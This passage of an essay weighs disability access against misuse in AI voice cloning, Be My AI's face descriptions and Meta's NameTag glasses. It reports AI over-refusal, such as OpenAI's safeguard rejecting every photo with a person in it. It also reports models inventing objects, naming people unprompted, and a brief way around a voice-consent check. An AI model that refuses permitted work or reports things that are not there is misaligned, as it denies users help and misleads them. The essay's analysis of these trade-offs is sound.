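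xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, introduced a much stricter check in 2026. As xAI's *Custom Voices* describes it, the speaker first reads a phrase aloud, and software transcribes it in real time to confirm the words. The system then computes a numerical description of the voice in that clip and compares it with the full recording, to make sure that both came from the same person. xAI says that customers cannot clone someone else or use a pre-existing recording. A determined fraudster might still play a clone from a weaker service into the microphone, as with Descript, but the check removes the easiest form of abuse.

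The same page advertises personalised voices for "individuals who have lost the ability to speak". By xAI's description, these people can't use the product, for the same reason that OpenAI's published rules exclude them. xAI also won't accept their old recordings. Either xAI has an unpublished exception, or it is advertising the product for patients whom its safeguards exclude.

### What the fraud figures count

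Official statistics show that voice-cloning fraud exists but not how common or costly it is. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the first edition to track AI separately, counts 22,364 AI-related complaints with $893 million in losses. Investment fraud accounts for about $632 million of that, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Much of the total could come from scams that used chatbots, fake profiles or doctored video but no cloned voice.

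The FBI's closest figure for losses to cloned voices is the $5 million or so that victims reported losing to distress scams. That figure could be too low or too high. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentions AI, so the figure leaves out victims who never suspected a clone. It may also include people who blamed AI when the caller was a person imitating someone convincingly over a poor connection. Scammers also use cloned voices in other schemes, such as calls that ask an employee to wire money. Businesses lost more than $30 million to AI-related schemes of that type, but the FBI doesn't say how much of this involved a voice.

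The Consumer Federation of America opens its case against Speechify with the FTC's figure of $3.5 billion lost to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level. That total covers people who pretended to be a bank or a government office by any means, including plain text messages, so it doesn't measure how much cloning added to the losses.

Financial losses are also an incomplete measure of harm. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a call from someone who sounded like his son, crying and saying he was in jail after hitting a pregnant woman's car. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), his real son called before he sent any money, so a count of losses would leave out his fright. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) collected 569 incidents from databases and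 1,067 direct reports. They sorted the risks into 82 kinds, many of which have little to do with fraud. In one incident, a high school athletic director cloned the principal's voice to fabricate racist remarks.

### How far the medical need supports open sale

The best medical argument for selling voice cloning openly is that the sales fund the technology. Seven thousand patients with free licences could not have funded a model that works in 32 languages and can rebuild a voice from eight seconds of old tape. If ElevenLabs had served only hospitals, Ezekiel might still be using a stock voice. Project Revoice depended on a charity's campaign and, in Quinn's case, on interviews he had given as a famous man.

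This is a good reason to let companies sell synthetic speech, and even cloning, but not to let them sell cloning with a tick-box as the only check on consent. Podcasters, audiobook narrators and companies with a brand voice can all read a phrase into a microphone, as xAI and OpenAI both require. A company could make this live check standard and send patients who cannot speak through a charity and a manual review. ElevenLabs already handles patients this way. Stricter checks would cost it some sales and annoy some honest customers, but patients would lose very little.

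Free software weakens the case for such checks but doesn't remove it. Sharma and colleagues note that open-source models now produce state-of-the-art quality on a home computer, so a skilled fraudster can avoid every company's safeguards. But many fraudsters lack the skill or would rather not bother, and a website that does the work for $19 a month is useful to them. Nobody has measured how many would give up if the websites blocked them.

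When charities vet applicants, patients must produce documents while they are ill, and people with temporary voice loss don't qualify. Others live where no partner charity covers their condition. If they can still speak, a publicly available product with a live voice check may be their only option. Patients who can't speak and have no partner charity lose most when public checks get stricter, so a company should let any treating doctor or speech therapist vouch for a patient before it tightens those checks.

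Selling voice cloning with fewer restrictions would do little to close the gap between 7,000 people and a million. ElevenLabs can issue another licence at almost no cost, but somebody still has to tell patients to bank their voices before their speech fails, find and clean up old recordings, and set up the cloned voice on an eye-controlled keyboard. About 40 percent of adELA's members see a speech therapist. Luis Carrascosa, an adELA board member, expects that in theory all of them will eventually need the system, although some will die before they do.

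## Face descriptions for blind users of Be My Eyes

Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people by video with sighted volunteers, who can read out a label or describe what is in front of the camera. In March 2023 the company began testing an AI tool that could do some of this work. Early testers wanted descriptions of the faces in photos and could get them until OpenAI's safeguards blocked this use, whereas the patients in the voice cases had trouble getting a capability in the first place because of checks against fraud.

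### From 200 testers to 16,000

The tool, Be My AI, sent photos from a user's phone to GPT-4 with vision, a version of OpenAI's model that accepts images, and returned a description. The user could ask follow-up questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool between March and early August. By September it had 16,000 testers, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, or about one and a half each. Be My Eyes had 500,000 blind and low-vision users. This level of use is good evidence that people valued the tool, but OpenAI published no measure of how much it helped with any particular task.

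One early tester was Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand who hosts a podcast about living with blindness. He told The New York Times, in a report that Deccan Herald reprinted, that he had learned from a single photo which dispensers in a hotel bathroom held shampoo, conditioner and shower gel. He also tried a social media picture whose caption described only a happy woman with blond hair. The model added that she wore a dark blue shirt and was taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could ask about her shoes.

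*Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (2024), a study of Be My AI's early users, describes other people using it in similar ways, to explore pictures that friends had posted and to check their own before sharing them. One participant contrasted Be My AI with Facebook's automatic captions, which might read only "picture of five people". Most pictures that friends send each other have people in them, so a tool that cannot describe faces loses much of its social value.

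### Why OpenAI obscured faces

By July 2023 the app had stopped describing faces to Mosen and instead gave a message that it had obscured them for privacy. He was disappointed and felt he should have the same information as a sighted person.

Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, explained the company's worries to the Times. The model could identify some people by their faces, mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not other employees. It was therefore much less powerful than Clearview AI or PimEyes, which are built to search the internet for a face. But a public release would have gone beyond what American technology companies generally considered acceptable.

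Agarwal also expected the model to invent names. It might, for example, give one well-known technology executive's name for a photo of another. OpenAI was concerned that the model would make inappropriate guesses about someone's gender or emotional state. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* points out that OpenAI had earlier found gender and age bias in CLIP, another of its vision models, which gave it reason to expect bias in this one.

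Privacy law was another concern. Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, which includes a faceprint, a numerical description of a face that lets software match it to other images of the same person. Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act unanimously in 2008. The act requires a private company to tell people in writing what biometric data it is collecting or storing, according to ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*. A blind person who photographs a busy street can't give written notice to everyone in it.

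It is less clear whether the act covers mere descriptions, since software can report a grey beard and a smile without working out whose they are. *Getting BIPA Right*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that in May 2024 federal trial courts still disagreed about whether the act applied to face scans that could not identify anyone, and argues that it should not. OpenAI's model could recognize some faces, so the company was in a weaker position than one whose software could never identify people.

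### Photos with people in them disappear

In September the restriction became much broader. Peggy Kern, a tester, described the change in a voice message to Mosen's podcast, Living Blindfully. When she first got the tool it blocked faces, but she still enjoyed hearing what people were wearing or doing. Then the descriptions began to include faces, and she wrote to thank the company. A few days later the app began rejecting every photo with a person in it, even a selfie she had taken to check her outfit. It no longer described the setting in those photos either.

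David Redmond, a blind user writing for the Irish sight loss charity Vision Ireland, had the same problem, as did two of his colleagues. He recalled heated arguments in Facebook groups, where many users blamed Be My Eyes. Another of Mosen's listeners, Kevin from Malaysia, called the limits "paternalistic" and argued that blind people were as capable as anyone else of being discreet with sensitive information. Mosen blamed Illinois. He had heard that the companies might check users' locations and withhold face descriptions only there, but he said that blind people in Illinois should have the information too.

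Be My Eyes sided with its users in a statement of 18 September 2023, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*. It called the lack of face descriptions "frustrating and disappointing" but accepted that OpenAI's privacy concerns were legitimate. It stressed that it was asking for basic descriptions of people, not identification, which raised harder legal questions. It also warned that it might not be able to restore face descriptions fully in the short term.

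The next morning it updated its privacy policy, and soon afterwards Be My AI was describing faces again. Redmond asked the chief executive what had changed and learned only that the feature was currently working. The timing suggests that the protests mattered, but the companies may already have been working on a fix.

### Describing, recognising and naming

Blind users argued that sighted people can see what others look like, so equal access means blind people should be able to get the same information from a machine. The strength of this argument depends on which ability the machine is meant to have.

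| Ability | Example | Does a sighted person have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describing a face | The woman opposite has grey hair and is smiling | Yes, for anyone in view |
| Recognising someone the user knows | Your brother has just come in | Yes, for most people they have met |
| Naming a stranger | The man at the bus stop is called Peter Hall | No |

The argument for letting Be My AI describe faces is strong, because every sighted person on a bus can already see a passenger's hair and expression. The main difference from a glance is that a photo leaves a copy on two companies' servers. Kevin answered that the companies shouldn't keep the images for long, which seems right. Be My Eyes now deletes photos after 30 days unless the user saves them.

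The equal-access argument supports recognising people at least as strongly as it supports describing their faces. Sighted people recognise their friends by sight, whereas a blind person may not know that a friend is in the room until the friend speaks. A user can also ask a friend for permission to store a reference photo, which is impossible with strangers. However, a reference photo doesn't show whether its subject is a friend or someone the user is stalking, so a tool that accepted any photo would also help stalkers. To prevent this, the tool might require the friend to enrol in person, much as some voice companies require a speaker to read a phrase aloud. Even then, the software would have to examine the faces of people nearby, without their consent, to rule them out.

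The argument fails for strangers' names, because sighted people can't tell a stranger's name from their face. A tool that named strangers would give blind users a new power over the people around them, and a general release would give sighted users the same power. Someone may have a good reason to want that power, but they would need a different argument for it.

Public figures are a complication because a sighted reader can recognise a president in a news photo, and equal access is a fair argument for telling a blind reader who it is. But the model may also recognise many people who have a Wikipedia page but whom hardly any passer-by would know, and naming them would mean naming strangers. OpenAI asked in its system card whether models should identify figures such as Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, and left the question open.

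Redmond compared the dispute to a blind passenger taking a guide dog in a taxi. The passenger's right to bring the dog overrides the driver's objection, and Redmond wondered whether a right to accurate descriptions should similarly override the wishes of people who don't want AI to analyse their faces. The comparison works quite well for describing people, which imposes little on them, but badly for naming them, because a guide dog doesn't reveal the driver's identity.

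### An exception for one product

Be My AI officially launched on 25 September 2023, the date of the system card. OpenAI wrote that it was designing safeguards to let the Be My Eyes product describe the features of faces and people without naming anyone. Its reasons were the benefits to blind and low-vision users and a "more equitable experience" for them. It also hoped someday to let these users identify people "just like sighted people do". That comparison fits recognising a friend but not naming a stranger, which sighted people can't do by sight either.

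For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse when a user asked who was in a photo, whether two photos showed the same person, or what someone's age or race was. In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI and studied 50 of its descriptions, most from its first months. Be My AI described people's hair and expression, but it also gave their gender, approximate age and sometimes ethnicity. One woman was glad to learn from a picture that her friend was East Asian, which she said a blind person doesn't always know.

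OpenAI had granted the permission only for Be My Eyes, so a blind person using ChatGPT got the same refusals as anyone else. Be My Eyes now offers Be My AI to all users of iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers, and its instructions don't mention any proof of blindness. This spares blind people a medical check, and since the app doesn't name anyone, it would tell a sighted person little that they couldn't see for themselves.

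### What the refusal figures measure

OpenAI reported that it could make the model refuse more than 98 percent of requests to identify a person and reduce its accuracy to 0 percent. The tests used photos of celebrities and members of Congress from public collections, and photos of employees to represent private and semi-private people.

In OpenAI's accuracy tests, the model chose among five answers, so random guessing would be right about a fifth of the time. A score of zero therefore shows that OpenAI had stopped the model from giving the right answer in the test, not that the model was unable to recognise anyone. The result is even less informative for the employees, since by Agarwal's account the model didn't know most of their faces.

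The figures also don't cover cases where the tool names someone unprompted. Redmond reported that Be My AI had once done this, and concluded that it did recognise faces even if its makers had not designed it to. OpenAI did not say how well the safeguard worked against people who tried to get around it. It called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect".

OpenAI did not publish the figure blind users needed, which was how often the model refused harmless requests to describe someone. A developer can reach a 100 percent refusal rate by blocking every photo with a person in it, which is roughly what Kern and Redmond experienced. Readers can therefore learn little about a safeguard from a high refusal rate unless the developer also reports how many harmless requests it blocks.

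### Confident errors

Testers complained about mistakes as well as missing face descriptions. One told OpenAI that the model had "very confidently" listed an item that was not on a menu, and it described buttons to Mosen that his remote control did not have. According to OpenAI, errors became rarer and milder during the pilot. Be My Eyes still told users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross a street, and never to let AI replace a white cane or trained guide dog. Users could switch to a human volunteer when they doubted an answer.

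Four of the 14 people whom Xie and colleagues interviewed had heard Be My AI describe things that were not there. One of them heard it describe an object behind her. She checked and found nothing, then asked a sighted person, who confirmed this.

It also made mistakes about people. Once it mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong. Another time it called someone "an old woman" because her hair was grey, and the user who reported this would have preferred to hear only that the woman had grey hair. Such problems existed before chatbots. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021), which discusses the automatic captions Facebook introduced in 2016, warns that visual markers of identity are often tied to social categories with troubling histories. Sighted people who misjudge age or gender can look again, but a blind user who gets only the conclusion has less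 to go on, so describing visible features is safer than applying a label.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the app pass questions about a person's identity to a human assistant instead of refusing them. The model would then not have to make a sensitive judgement, but the user would have to show a private photo to a stranger.

Newer models still make mistakes. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro describe 92 photos that blind people had taken, each with a question in mind that the model wasn't shown. The descriptions answered the question in 63 percent of cases, which rose to 76 percent when the model also received questions that blind people had asked about similar pictures. Some of the failures were accurate descriptions that left out what the person wanted to know. Others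 were factual errors. For a thermostat set to 75 degrees, one version of the description said 73 and the other said 77. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues mention that people use these apps to read medication labels, which Be My Eyes warns against. If a user has no other way to read the label when they need to, the warning helps the company more than the user.

### What blind users can get in 2026

In August 2026, Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* still had the rule from the pilot that the tool describes faces but does not identify people. The tool also doesn't describe faces for users in Illinois, where Mosen had hoped blind people would not lose out. Be My Eyes believes its descriptions comply with the Illinois act, but says it is being cautious because past lawsuits under the act have cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. The explanation calls the 2008 act 15 years old, so the company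 probably wrote it in 2023 and may not have reconsidered it since.

General assistants now come with few published limits on describing people. Anyone can give ChatGPT a photo, even on the free plan, and the limitations listed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* cover things like medical scans and rotated text but don't mention faces. ChatGPT may still decline some questions about a person's age or race. Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for its Claude models, prohibits using Claude to name people in images but lists no similar prohibition on describing them.

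The exception that allowed face descriptions for blind users now seems to be the general rule. There is no good evidence that their case caused the change. OpenAI had already written in 2023 that it hoped to relax its refusals in low-risk contexts as its methods improved. Blind people benefit because they no longer depend on one app's special permission. But anyone with a folder of photos can now also ask a model to sort strangers by apparent age or race, which OpenAI's original arrangement made harder.

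Companies differ on whether their AI models should name people in pictures. Claude refuses, while Meta has planned to name people through its smart glasses. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro readily offered names for two people in a deliberately obscured picture. It suggested the politician Nigel Farage and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, failed to recognize the actor Leonardo DiCaprio, and gave different names when the researchers repeated the question. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), a version of the model InternVL3.5 named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly in all their photos but failed to name the footballer Lionel Messi in any of four photos, twice mistaking him for Cristiano Ronaldo. A blind user may repeat such a mistake to other people, whereas a sighted user can often spot it.

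General assistants have made less progress on recognising a friend, although the equal-access argument for it is strong. *MMPB* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by showing it a labelled photo of a person and asking whether the same person appeared in a new picture. The model tended to answer "Unknown". When asked why, it cited safety rules rather than a lack of ability. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one matches OpenAI's 2023 rule against comparing two photos. The rule treats a stranger's photo the same as one that a blind user's brother has given her so that she will know when he walks in.

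## Face recognition in Meta's smart glasses

Meta has built face recognition software, which it calls NameTag internally, for the camera glasses it sells under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. The software could alert a blind woman when her brother walks in. Meta has not released it. In 2025 the company planned to offer it first at a conference for blind people and then to the general public, and critics accuse Meta of using blind people as cover. Blind people do want to know who is in the room, but some versions Meta considered would have given wearers much more information than that.

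### From photo tagging to the memo

Facebook knew of this need years before it sold glasses. Its researchers learned from blind users that difficulty recognising other people kept them from taking a full part in social life and made them feel less safe. *Designing a face recognition application for people with visual impairments* (2018) describes the researchers' prototype, a program inside the Messenger app that helped users recognise their Facebook friends and tell whether a friend was smiling. The researchers had first interviewed eight people, too few to show how common the need is. But they published this work seven years before Meta planned the conference launch, so the company did not make up the need to sell glasses.

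Facebook was also using face recognition on a much larger scale, to tag people in users' photos. It paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over the tagging under Illinois' biometric privacy act. In 2021 it shut the system down and deleted more than a billion faceprints (Digital Trends, *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*). The first Ray-Ban glasses came out that year without face recognition, reportedly because of technical problems and ethical concerns (MacRumors, *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*).

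Owners could still add face recognition themselves. In 2024 two Harvard students used the glasses with PimEyes, a face search service, to identify strangers on the Boston subway. Meta responded that a small white light on the frame shows when the glasses are recording. NameTag could have extended the existing ability to identify strangers to people who would never have gone to the trouble of linking two products.

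Meta began discussing a release of NameTag in early 2025. A May 2025 memo from its hardware division, Reality Labs, described a plan to release it first to people attending a conference for the blind, but that launch never happened. The New York Times reported on the memo in February 2026. According to *Meta reportedly wants to add face recognition to smart glasses* (Roth, 2026), Meta intended to launch at a time of political upheaval, when "many civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be busy with other concerns, a sentence from the memo that critics have quoted ever since. Meta told the Times that it often heard of interest in this kind of feature, that some products already offered it, and that it was "still thinking through options".

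In the same month as the memo, Meta publicly described other ways the glasses could help disabled people. In *How We're Advancing Accessibility at Meta*, Williams (2025) announced that wearers could now get more detailed answers from the glasses' AI assistant. Meta was also about to extend Call a Volunteer, which connects blind wearers to sighted volunteers, to 18 countries. Volunteers can describe a person who comes in, but they have no way of recognizing someone the wearer knows, such as a brother.

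### Two letters and a deleted feature

On the day the Times published its story, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, asked the FTC and state authorities to investigate. On 31 March, EPIC and 63 other organisations wrote to Meta, its eyewear partner EssilorLuxottica, the White House and several regulators, according to EPIC (2026). In the letter, which the Consumer Federation of America organised, they argue that face recognition in the glasses would help scammers, blackmailers, stalkers and authoritarian regimes. They don't mention blind users. The signatories include the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network and groups that support survivors of abuse, but no organisation of blind people.

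The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) led a second letter on 13 April. Its 75 signers called the plan "a red line society must not cross" and argued that nobody could get meaningful consent from everyone affected (ACLU of Massachusetts, 2026). They were objecting to the naming of strangers, but their point about consent also applies to a tool that recognises only friends, because it has to scan everyone in view.

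On 4 June, WIRED reported that much of NameTag was already in the companion app for Meta's glasses, which was on more than 50 million phones. Meta had added the code as early as January, and removed nearly all of it a day after the report. According to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026), Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, at first said the company couldn't answer questions about how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". After the removal, he called the feature "purely exploratory" and said the company had made no final decision. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called WIRED's reporting "absolutely dishonest".

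Stone's first statement was true only in a narrow sense. Customers couldn't use NameTag, and software companies often ship unfinished code that they later drop. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined the app and confirmed that it contained NameTag's code. EFF also reported a test by another researcher, who connected a phone to a computer and manually added a face to the app's database. The glasses detected that face when it came into view.

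### From a face to a name

The code that WIRED and EFF examined shows how Meta built the feature to work:

1. The camera in the glasses captures whoever is in front of the wearer, and a model in the phone app finds the faces in the image.
2. A second model crops each face.
3. A third model turns the cropped face into a faceprint, in this case a series of 2,048 numbers.
4. The app compares the new faceprint with those in a database on the user's phone.
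5. If it finds a match, it shows an alert that it has recognised a person. If not, it stores the cropped image and the faceprint on the phone for later processing.

Two pictures of the same person rarely produce identical faceprints, because the light and the angle differ. Face recognition software therefore accepts a match when two faceprints are similar enough, and its makers have to decide how similar. The glasses will fail to recognize a friend if the threshold is too strict, and will sometimes give a stranger a friend's name if it is too lenient, so a blind wearer might open the door to the wrong man. Meta does not appear to have published any error rates for NameTag.

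The storage of unrecognised faces is harder to explain than the matching. A tool for recognising friends needs to keep a new face briefly, since the wearer may want to save it after an introduction, but it doesn't need to keep the face of every passer-by. Meta declined to tell WIRED how long the app would keep these images or whether the data would ever go to the company's servers.

Matching faces on the phone gives passers-by some privacy, because Meta doesn't have to receive a picture of each one. But the glasses could still name a stranger whose faceprint was in the database. At four bytes per number, a common size, a faceprint takes up about 8 kilobytes, so a thousand acquaintances would need 8 megabytes and a million strangers 8 gigabytes, which many phones could hold. Meta would not say whether it had already created the face profiles that NameTag would use. The code also contained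 a link for opening a recognised person's profile, which could have been the wearer's own notes or an Instagram page.

### Whose faces the glasses would know

In July 2026, a month after calling WIRED's report dishonest, Bosworth defended the idea of face recognition in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. According to Social Media Today, he said that blind people's most frequent request was to know who was in the room with them. He said they only wanted to know which of the people they knew were there, and weren't asking for "a global central database of faces". The glasses would recognise people who had introduced themselves to the wearer in person, or whom the wearer had told the glasses to remember. The data would stay encrypted on the wearer's device.

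That is narrower than either option reported in February. Meta was then considering whether to recognise only people the wearer knows through one of its platforms, or also people the wearer may not know but who have a public account on a Meta site such as Instagram. It had reportedly decided against letting wearers look up literally anyone. The assessments of each option in the table's last two columns do not come from Meta.

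| Whom the glasses would recognise | Where the faceprints would come from | Would this tell a blind wearer which people she knows are present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People she has met and saved | The wearer adds each person face to face | Yes, once she has added them |
| Her contacts on Meta's platforms | Probably photos that Meta already holds | Partly, since some friends have no account and some contacts are people she has never met |
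| Anyone with a public account | Probably photos on those accounts | Yes for some friends, but it would name strangers as well |

Bosworth's description of what blind people want supports only the first option. The second has one practical advantage for someone who has just lost her sight, because she could have hundreds of friends and might need years to meet and add them all. It also has a history as an accessibility tool, since Facebook's prototype worked with Facebook friends in 2018. But a person who accepted a friend request ten years ago did not agree to have a camera recognize them in a café. Meta could ask each contact for permission first.

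The equal-access argument that blind users made for face descriptions doesn't cover recognising anyone with a public account, since most of those people would be strangers. A person who makes an Instagram account public has agreed to let strangers see the photos, which is different from agreeing to let a stranger on a train find the account by looking at its owner.

Bosworth also wanted the feature for people like himself. He told Thompson that he often met people at parties whose names he couldn't remember, which Meta calls "the cocktail party problem". A tool limited to people the wearer has already met might do so little harm that avoiding this embarrassment would justify selling it to everyone. But that is an argument from convenience, and blind users' need doesn't support it, because their need would justify an exception for them whatever Meta decided about everyone else.

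His other example was a veterans' group for people with traumatic brain injuries, who often struggle with memory. They want to know whom they are talking to, how they know the person and what has happened between them. To help with this, the glasses would need some record of earlier meetings as well as a name. Meta is reportedly working on "super-sensing" glasses whose cameras and sensors run continually to keep a record of the wearer's day. It was testing a prototype in July while also acting against covert recording with its existing glasses, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*. Such a record could help people with memory loss more than almost anyone, but it would also include everyone they spoke to. Dictating a short note after each conversation would be far less intrusive, but someone with a poor memory might forget to do it.

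Meta does not appear to have published any count of the requests Bosworth described. The 2018 interviews support his account, but they also come from the company. *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026), which is otherwise very critical of Meta, offers some outside support. It says that some blind people already use other apps with face recognition as accessibility aids, but notes long-standing concerns about the apps' accuracy.

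Meta doesn't seem to have launched NameTag since the interview. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), published in late September, still reports that the company had removed the feature and reached "no final decision" about it.

### What blind people value in the glasses now

Many blind people like the glasses Meta already sells. Donald Overton, an American veteran who lost his sight in a blast in Iraq, uses them to find his way through airports and read menus. He used to carry a backpack full of assistive devices, and he says in Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) that he can now have "a normal date night" with his wife. Noah Currier, a veteran with quadriplegia, uses the glasses to take photos and videos entirely by voice.

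These examples come from the company's publicity, but people with no product to sell say similar things. In *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community*, from CBS News, Emeline Lakrout, a legally blind New Yorker who runs marathons and climbs, says the glasses make everyday tasks quicker and leave her less tired. Two users interviewed by BridgingApps mentioned reading text and identifying things around them. One uses the glasses to read her mail, find items in her kitchen and connect to Aira, which provides live human help.

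None of these uses involves recognising a face. They are good evidence that the glasses help people, but offer little evidence that the glasses need NameTag. The glasses already read menus and mail, so NameTag's marginal benefit would be only what it added to those uses. A person can welcome the glasses and oppose the feature. Consumer Reports signed the March letter against face recognition. For its *Can Meta Glasses Guide the Blind?*, it also bought a pair at retail and asked Lachi, a legally blind recording artist, to try them as a navigation aid.

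Several organisations of blind people work with Meta or teach their members to use the glasses. The American Council of the Blind has a web page about them, *Meta AI Glasses and ACB*, and both users BridgingApps interviewed learned about them through the council's calls or workshops. The Blinded Veterans Association helped Meta write a training guide, and rehabilitation centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs use the glasses with blind veterans, according to Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs*. Techwalla adds that this adoption does not prove clinical benefit but is more informative than a press release.

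In June 2026 Meta offered free glasses to every legally blind veteran in the United States. AI Brief's *Meta will donate AI glasses to every blind U.S. veteran* (2026) reports that more than 130,000 people are eligible and that the Blinded Veterans Association is among the groups that will train them. The offer came a week after Meta deleted the NameTag code, but a programme of that size must have taken longer than a week to plan. In August Meta gave 15,000 pairs to Vision Ireland, the Irish sight loss charity, according to Moon's *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses* (2026).

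The glasses start at about $400, so these are valuable gifts, and the training may be worth as much to someone who has never used a voice assistant. The donations have also brought Meta friendly coverage, such as WFTV's *Meta unveils AI-powered glasses to help blind veterans navigate daily life* (2026). A charity that accepts the glasses as they are now has not endorsed face recognition. Accepting them might make it harder for the charity to criticise Meta later, though there is no sign that any charity has held back for this reason. It might also give the charity some say in how Meta designs its products.

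If every eligible veteran took a pair, the American and Irish donations together would come to about 145,000 pairs, or about 2 percent of the more than seven million that EssilorLuxottica sold in 2025. Many blind people buy their own, but if Meta turned on NameTag for everyone, blind people would probably still be a small share of those who got it.

### The people in view

Face recognition poses the greatest risk to people who are trying not to be found. The signers of the ACLU's letter include organisations that work with survivors of domestic violence, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. The letter warns that wearers could silently identify people and match their names to information about their habits, health and relationships. EPIC quotes the letter's mention of stalkers and abusers among these wearers.

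How much NameTag would help a stalker depends on which version Meta released. If it recognised public accounts, a man who noticed a woman at a bus stop could learn her name and often use it to find out where she lived or worked. Bosworth's version wouldn't name her unless he had already met her. It also wouldn't add much for an abuser looking for a former partner, since he can recognise her himself.

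Bosworth's version could still be abused. By his account, a wearer could add someone by telling the glasses who the person was, so the person might never know. If wearers could also add a face from a photo, an abuser could ask friends to add his former partner and tell him if their glasses identified her. Requiring people to be present and agree aloud before they are added would prevent most of this, but it would exclude those who can't speak.

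Disabled people are also among those at risk, and Aboulafia points out that they are disproportionately likely to experience stalking and violence from a partner. A blind passer-by can't see the warning light on the frame, which Meta cited after the Boston experiment. Aboulafia describes the light as small, dim and hard even for sighted people to notice from more than a couple of feet away, and the March letter says that wearers can easily disable it. Face recognition might therefore help a blind woman recognise her friends but also let strangers identify her without her being able to see it happening.

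Blind people would be affected by NameTag both as wearers and as passers-by, whereas the patients in the voice cloning cases were seldom in both positions. This makes blind people's views more important to the decision, but the fact that they want the feature can't settle it, because they may want it for themselves without wanting strangers to have it.

### Whether accessibility was a cover

Aboulafia, who leads work on disability rights and technology at the American advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, writes that Meta tried to use accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for a tool that threatens everyone's privacy. Aboulafia compares this with a television advertisement in which the doorbell camera company Ring showed its product finding lost puppies. Aboulafia also predicts that when such products do harm, people will blame the disabled users in whose name companies sold them.

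The American Foundation for the Blind has similar doubts, and Aboulafia quotes it as calling the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". That criticism fits Meta's description of the glasses as a product for everyone that disabled people may find particularly useful. The glasses can still help a blind person a great deal, and a mass-market product is often cheaper than specialised equipment. But a company that designs for everyone may not consider whether a blind passer-by can detect the recording light.

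In February a column in The Verge, *Meta will ruin its smart glasses by being Meta*, reported that blind people had said the glasses changed their lives, but that some people in the field resented how Meta seemed to present face recognition as an accessibility feature. *Liberation, or lock-in?*, an essay on technology for disabled people, suggests a commercial reason for doing so. It argues that popularity with blind customers was the only real success Meta could advertise for the first version of the glasses.

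The reported parts of the memo support some of this charge. They show that Meta intended a general release from the start, expected opposition, and hoped to launch while its opponents were busy. They don't show why it wanted to begin with blind people. Meta may have thought that critics would hesitate to attack a feature that blind people were already using. It may also have wanted to start with the people who needed the feature most and would find its faults soonest, much as Be My AI began with a small group of blind testers. A conference would be a good place for a careful trial, since the organisers could ask everyone who registered for permission. Meta dropped the plan, so there is no way to tell which kind of launch it would have been.

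The remark about distracted critics concerns the timing and doesn't mention blind people. Aboulafia reads it together with the conference plan. Both come from the same memo, so the connection is a reasonable inference, though not an established fact.

In June, WIRED asked Meta whether it was building NameTag for blind or low-vision users, and Meta didn't answer. This is further evidence about its motives, though it is mixed. If Meta had wanted to use blind people to deflect criticism, the question gave it an obvious chance. A month later, after the bad publicity, Bosworth gave blind people's requests as his main argument. He may have been freer to talk by then, but the change makes it difficult to believe that accessibility had been the main purpose all along.

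Blind people would want to know who had come into the room even if Meta's motives were entirely cynical. Another letter to Meta accepts that face recognition may have real benefits for blind and visually impaired people, but objects to it on two grounds. The first is Meta's record of failing to protect its users' privacy. The second is that a wearer may pass thousands of people in a day who have no practical way to consent and may not even know that the glasses are identifying them. A company with a better record could answer the first objection, but the second would apply to any manufacturer. NameTag's code stored unmatched faces, and the second objection would be much weaker against glasses that deleted them immediately.

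Meta's motives matter most for judging how far to trust its limits. Bosworth promised that the glasses would recognize only people the wearer has met. That is the right limit for the need he described, but so far it seems to rest on one interview. The same three models could also run a version that names strangers, because the difference lies in the database. Meta could expand the database with an app update, and it had already been adding NameTag's code through updates for months before WIRED noticed. After the deletion, EFF warned that Meta had not necessarily changed its mind, and noted that the company would not say whether it planned to bring the system back.

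## Chatbots, voices and videos of the dead

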